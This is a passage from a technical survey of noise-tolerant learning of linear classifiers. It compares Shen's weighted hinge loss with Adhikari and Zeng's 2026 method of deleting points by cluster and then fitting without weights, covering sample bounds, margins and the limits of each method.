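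For at most 64 clusters, the noise tolerance is again a constant, 2⁻²⁸ in the revised version of the paper. The sample size is of order s² log⁵ d, ignoring factors that depend on ε and δ. For fixed s, increasing the number of features from 10,000 to a million multiplies log⁵ d by about 7.6 and, for ε = δ = 1%, multiplies the sample size in Shen's theorem by about 225.

The original 2025 theorem had a further factor 1/γ̄², where γ̄ is a part of the margin reserved for sampling error. When the margin is near the minimum, γ̄ can be as small as order 1/√d, which makes the factor order d and cancels the benefit of sparsity. The factor came from checking the pancakes in all permitted directions at once. Talwar had done this by covering the unit ball with small balls, but covering the sparse directions with balls of radius 1/√d takes far too many of them. The revised proof treats two directions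 as close if they give nearly the same value of w·x on every relevant difference between mirrored examples, even if the vectors themselves are not close. This reduces the number of examples needed for the pancakes to order s log⁴ d.

The variance condition on the weights now determines the sample size, because it needs order s² examples to hold over nearly sparse directions. Zeng and Shen also prove that every algorithm needs at least order s log d examples under these assumptions, even with a margin, so the upper and lower bounds differ by about a factor of s.

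## Deleting points by cluster and then fitting without weights, 2026

Zeng had earlier adapted the reweighted hinge loss to sparse halfspaces. Adhikari and Zeng (2026), in *Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers*, instead delete suspicious examples cluster by cluster and then minimise the unweighted hinge loss. They posted the paper in May 2026 and revised it in August. The method tolerates a constant rate of bounded contamination and handles any fixed number of classes.

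With k classes, a linear classifier has a vector w_y for each class y and gives x the label with the largest score w_y·x. The squared lengths of the k vectors must sum to at most 1. The data have margin γ if one choice of vectors gives the correct class a score at least γ above every other class on every clean example. The multiclass hinge loss of an example x with correct class y is the largest value of 1 − (w_y·x − w_z·x)/γ over all wrong classes z, or 0 if that is negative.

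### The algorithm

The algorithm needs the margin γ and a lower bound α on the share of the data in each cluster.

1. Cluster the points with a robust algorithm that ignores the labels.
2. Find the most common label in each cluster and delete every example in the cluster with a different label.
3. Minimise the total multiclass hinge loss over the remaining examples, all with weight 1.

In the earlier example with a million features, the clean clusters are centred at 0.1w* and −0.1w*, and 10% of the examples are corrupted points at w* with the label −1. This attack defeated the unweighted hinge loss. The corrupted points are closer to the positive centre than to the negative one, so if the clustering finds the two true centres, these points join the positive cluster and the second step deletes them all. The theorems below do not cover a noise rate of 10%, but the example shows how the labels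 help remove corrupted points.

### Finding the clusters

Clustering is the hard step. For a cluster that holds a third of the data, the other two thirds are outliers. The method comes from Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Clustering Mixtures of Bounded Covariance Distributions Under Optimal Separation*. They assume that cluster i has variance at most σ_i² in every direction, and that the centres of clusters i and j are at least a large constant times (σ_i + σ_j)/√α apart. The factor 1/√α is necessary because a cluster with variance σ² may have a share α of its points at distance σ/√α, where they look like a separate cluster. The algorithm knows α but not the variances:

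1. List possible standard deviations s, using the distances between pairs of points.
2. For each s, compute a short list of possible centres, at least one of which is close to the true centre of any cluster with that standard deviation.
3. Test the candidates in increasing order of s, skipping any that are close to a centre already accepted. Accept a candidate if some weights between 0 and 1, with a total of at least 0.97αn, give the points a small enough spread around it.
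4. Assign each point to the nearest accepted centre. Drop centres with too few points or too close to another centre, and run a filter within each remaining cluster.

The third step therefore uses weights, but only to decide whether a cluster exists. The program caps the sum of the 1/α largest variances rather than the variance in every direction, because a candidate may be off by a multiple of s/√α, which can add as much as order s²/α to the variance in one direction. The order of the tests matters because a large s could let the program assemble a false cluster from pieces of several small ones. The algorithm has already accepted the centres of those small clusters before it tests a large s.

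If the corrupted share is at most 0.01α, each true cluster keeps at least 95.5% of its points, and at most 0.03αn other points join it. With clusters of unequal size, the algorithm may split a true cluster into parts. For example, if four tight groups of equal size form two distant pairs and there are three true clusters, either pair could be the large cluster, and no amount of data can show which. Adhikari and Zeng avoid this problem by merging all parts with the same majority label.

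### Why surviving corrupted points pull weakly

A corrupted example that is not deleted has the majority label of its cluster. Its point x is the sum of the cluster's centre μ and the deviation x − μ. The centre is on the correct side for that label, so only the deviation can pull the classifier away from w*.

The final filter ensures that the average of (v·(x − μ))² within each cluster is at most C²σ² for every direction v of length 1, where C is a constant and σ bounds all the σ_i. At most ηn corrupted points survive, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their deviations add up to at most

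√(ηn) · √(C²σ²n) = Cσ√η · n

along any direction. The rest is the pancake argument of Talwar and Shen, with pancakes that are thin along all k vectors at once. Clean examples near a mislabelled point would pull harder than the corrupted ones, which is impossible at the minimum.

Shen's bound also depends on the square root of the noise rate, but it uses the variance around the origin, which grows with the centres' distance from it. If that distance increases from 2γ to 10γ, the highest noise rate his inequality allows falls about 13-fold. Measuring variance around the cluster centres avoids this drop.

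### The two theorems

Both theorems assume that every cluster holds at least a share α of the data, with α between 0.6/k and 1/k, and has variance at most σ² in every direction. The noise rate may be at most 1/(2¹²k²). With order k²(d log d + log(k/(εδ))) examples, the algorithm runs in polynomial time and reaches error ε with probability at least 1 − δ, if γ exceeds both 4Cσ and

- 8σ√(k/ε), when the clusters have bounded variance and no other restriction on their tails, or
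- 8σ(ln(k/ε) + 1), when the clusters are log-concave.

The difference comes from the width of the pancakes. Bounded variance only guarantees that all but a share β of the points lie within σ/√β of the centre along a given direction, while log-concave tails guarantee this within σ(ln(1/β) + 1). For two classes and ε = 1%, the required margin is 113σ under bounded variance and 50σ under log-concave tails. For ε = 0.01%, the margins are 1,131σ and 87σ. The number of examples is of the same order in both cases.

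The tolerable noise rate η falls as 1/k² because each cluster holds only about 1/k of the data, while the pull of the corrupted points is proportional to √η. For ten classes, the limit is about one corrupted example in 410,000. Adhikari and Zeng call this dependence on k a main limitation of variance-based methods and leave open whether a rate of order 1/k is possible.

The theorems also omit the separation between centres that the clustering requires. The margin provides part of it, since centres with different labels must be at least √2·γ apart. For a fixed number of classes, a larger constant C therefore gives enough separation between clusters with different labels. With many log-concave classes, however, the margin would also have to grow like σ√k. The margin does not constrain the distance between clusters with the same label, so their separation is an additional assumption.

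### Two classes, beside the weighted loss

The two definitions of margin differ by a factor of √2. A halfspace with direction w becomes a two-class classifier with the vectors w/√2 and −w/√2, whose squared lengths sum to 1. The difference between the two scores is √2·w·x, so a margin of γ in Shen's sense is √2·γ in the multiclass sense. All margins in the table are in Shen's sense, and σ is the standard deviation that he fixes at 1/√d.

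| | Shen, weights | Adhikari and Zeng, deletion, two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | malicious noise | bounded contamination |
| Noise rate | 2⁻³² | 2⁻¹⁴ |
| Clean clusters | up to 64 of equal size, which may overlap | up to 3, each at least 30% of the data, far apart |
| Tails | log-concave | log-concave or bounded variance |
| Centres | within 2γ of the origin | anywhere |
| Margin for ε = 1% | 85σ | 36σ if log-concave, 80σ if not, and at least an unspecified multiple of σ |
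| Examples | 2¹⁷ d ln⁴(8d/(εδ)) | order d log d + log(1/(εδ)) |
| Known in advance | γ, σ, and bounds on the centres' lengths and the noise rate | γ and a lower bound on the cluster shares |

A rate of 2⁻¹⁴ is one example in 16,384, compared with one in 4.3 billion for Shen. If the 25,000 film reviews in the IMDB experiments met the other conditions, this rate would allow one corrupted review.

Most of this gap comes from the number of clusters. With two clusters instead of 64, Shen's inequality allows a rate of 2⁻¹⁸, which leaves a gap of a factor of 16. Conversely, Adhikari and Zeng's argument would give a rate of about one in three million for 64 equal and separated clusters.

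Loose constants account for much of the rest. With exact constants, the weighted method tolerated 0.07% corruption for two clusters. The deletion method, also with exact constants, tolerates 0.5% for two equal clusters and ε = 1%, a limit set by the clustering step. Weighting reached 7.5% when the noise rate and the variance were known exactly and the centres were close to the origin. These figures come from sufficient conditions, so they do not show which method would tolerate more corruption in practice. Adhikari and Zeng report no experiments.

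### Is the result strictly stronger?

Adhikari and Zeng call their two-class result "strictly stronger than all prior works". That cannot be true, because some earlier algorithms need no margin and others need no assumption about the distribution. The claim makes sense only for results that assume both, and for those it is partly right. The theorem handles bounded contamination, which is a stronger adversary than malicious noise, and it also allows heavier tails, unequal clusters and centres far from the origin.

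But the new theorem does not cover every case that Shen's does. Suppose each class consists of four equal clusters, each holding 12.5% of the data. Shen's theorem allows this, while the two-class version of the new theorem requires each cluster to hold at least 30%. A smaller α would allow these clusters at a lower noise rate, but they would all still have to be far apart, even those with the same label.

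The proof by Diakonikolas and colleagues also requires the cluster centres to be very far apart, because the constant in front of (σ_i + σ_j)/√α exceeds 100,000. With 10,000 features, σ = 0.01 and two equal clusters, the centres would have to be more than 2,800 apart. Shen's theorem covers such data when the centres are between 1.7 and 3.4 apart. Although their proof does not cover clusters this close, a practical clustering algorithm would probably separate them easily, since the centres are at least 170 standard deviations apart.

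Two of the claimed advantages are smaller than they look. First, the new theorem allows any σ, while Shen fixes it at 1/√d. Dividing every point by σ√d reduces the general case to Shen's, so the only advantage is that the new algorithm does not need σ as an input.

The second is that nobody had reached a constant rate of bounded contamination under these conditions. Adhikari and Zeng say this is because earlier proofs needed the remaining clean examples to be a random sample. Li's later extension of the weighted method also reaches a constant rate, but Li describes it as less thoroughly checked than the main results of the same paper.

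### Where the gain comes from

The constant noise rate does not depend on deleting points. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound above holds for any weights between 0 and 1, so soft weights could replace the filter within each cluster without changing the argument. Conversely, Shen considered a filter followed by the ordinary hinge loss a promising alternative to his weights. His bound on the corrupted points' pull uses only their number and variance, so it would also apply to the points that survive the filter, up to constants.

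If each class is a single cluster, the first two steps already give a classifier, which labels a new point by its nearest centre. For two classes, this classifier is a halfspace with a threshold. At the separation that the clustering proof requires, it mislabels a point only if the point lies more than 100,000 standard deviations from its centre. Under bounded variance alone, the probability of this is less than one in a billion. The hinge loss matters when a class has several clusters, because the nearest-centre rule is then no longer linear. The required margin grows as ε falls because of the hinge-loss analysis.

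Labels help too. Shen's weights depend only on the points, and Li constructed data on which all such weights do badly. Two small clean clusters, together holding a share 2η of the data, lie on opposite sides of the centre at distance σ/√η from it, and the adversary adds a share η of points from the same two clusters. Weights that obey the variance cap and ignore the labels leave the corrupted points, on average, with a total pull of order σ√η · n, the same order as Shen's upper bound.

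If those points have false labels, a majority vote within each cluster would identify them, since clean points outnumber them two to one. The guarantee of Adhikari and Zeng does not cover this case either, because their clustering step needs every cluster to hold at least 100 times the corrupted share.

One could weight each example by the share of its cluster that has the same label, instead of deleting the minority labels, which is the same as giving them weight 0. In a cluster where 97% of the labels agree, the minority would keep a weight of 0.03. A rare clean group that lies among points of another class would then keep a little influence, whereas the majority vote deletes it entirely. The theorems largely exclude such groups by assuming large, separated clusters, but real data may contain them. Neither Shen nor Adhikari and Zeng analyse weights of this kind.
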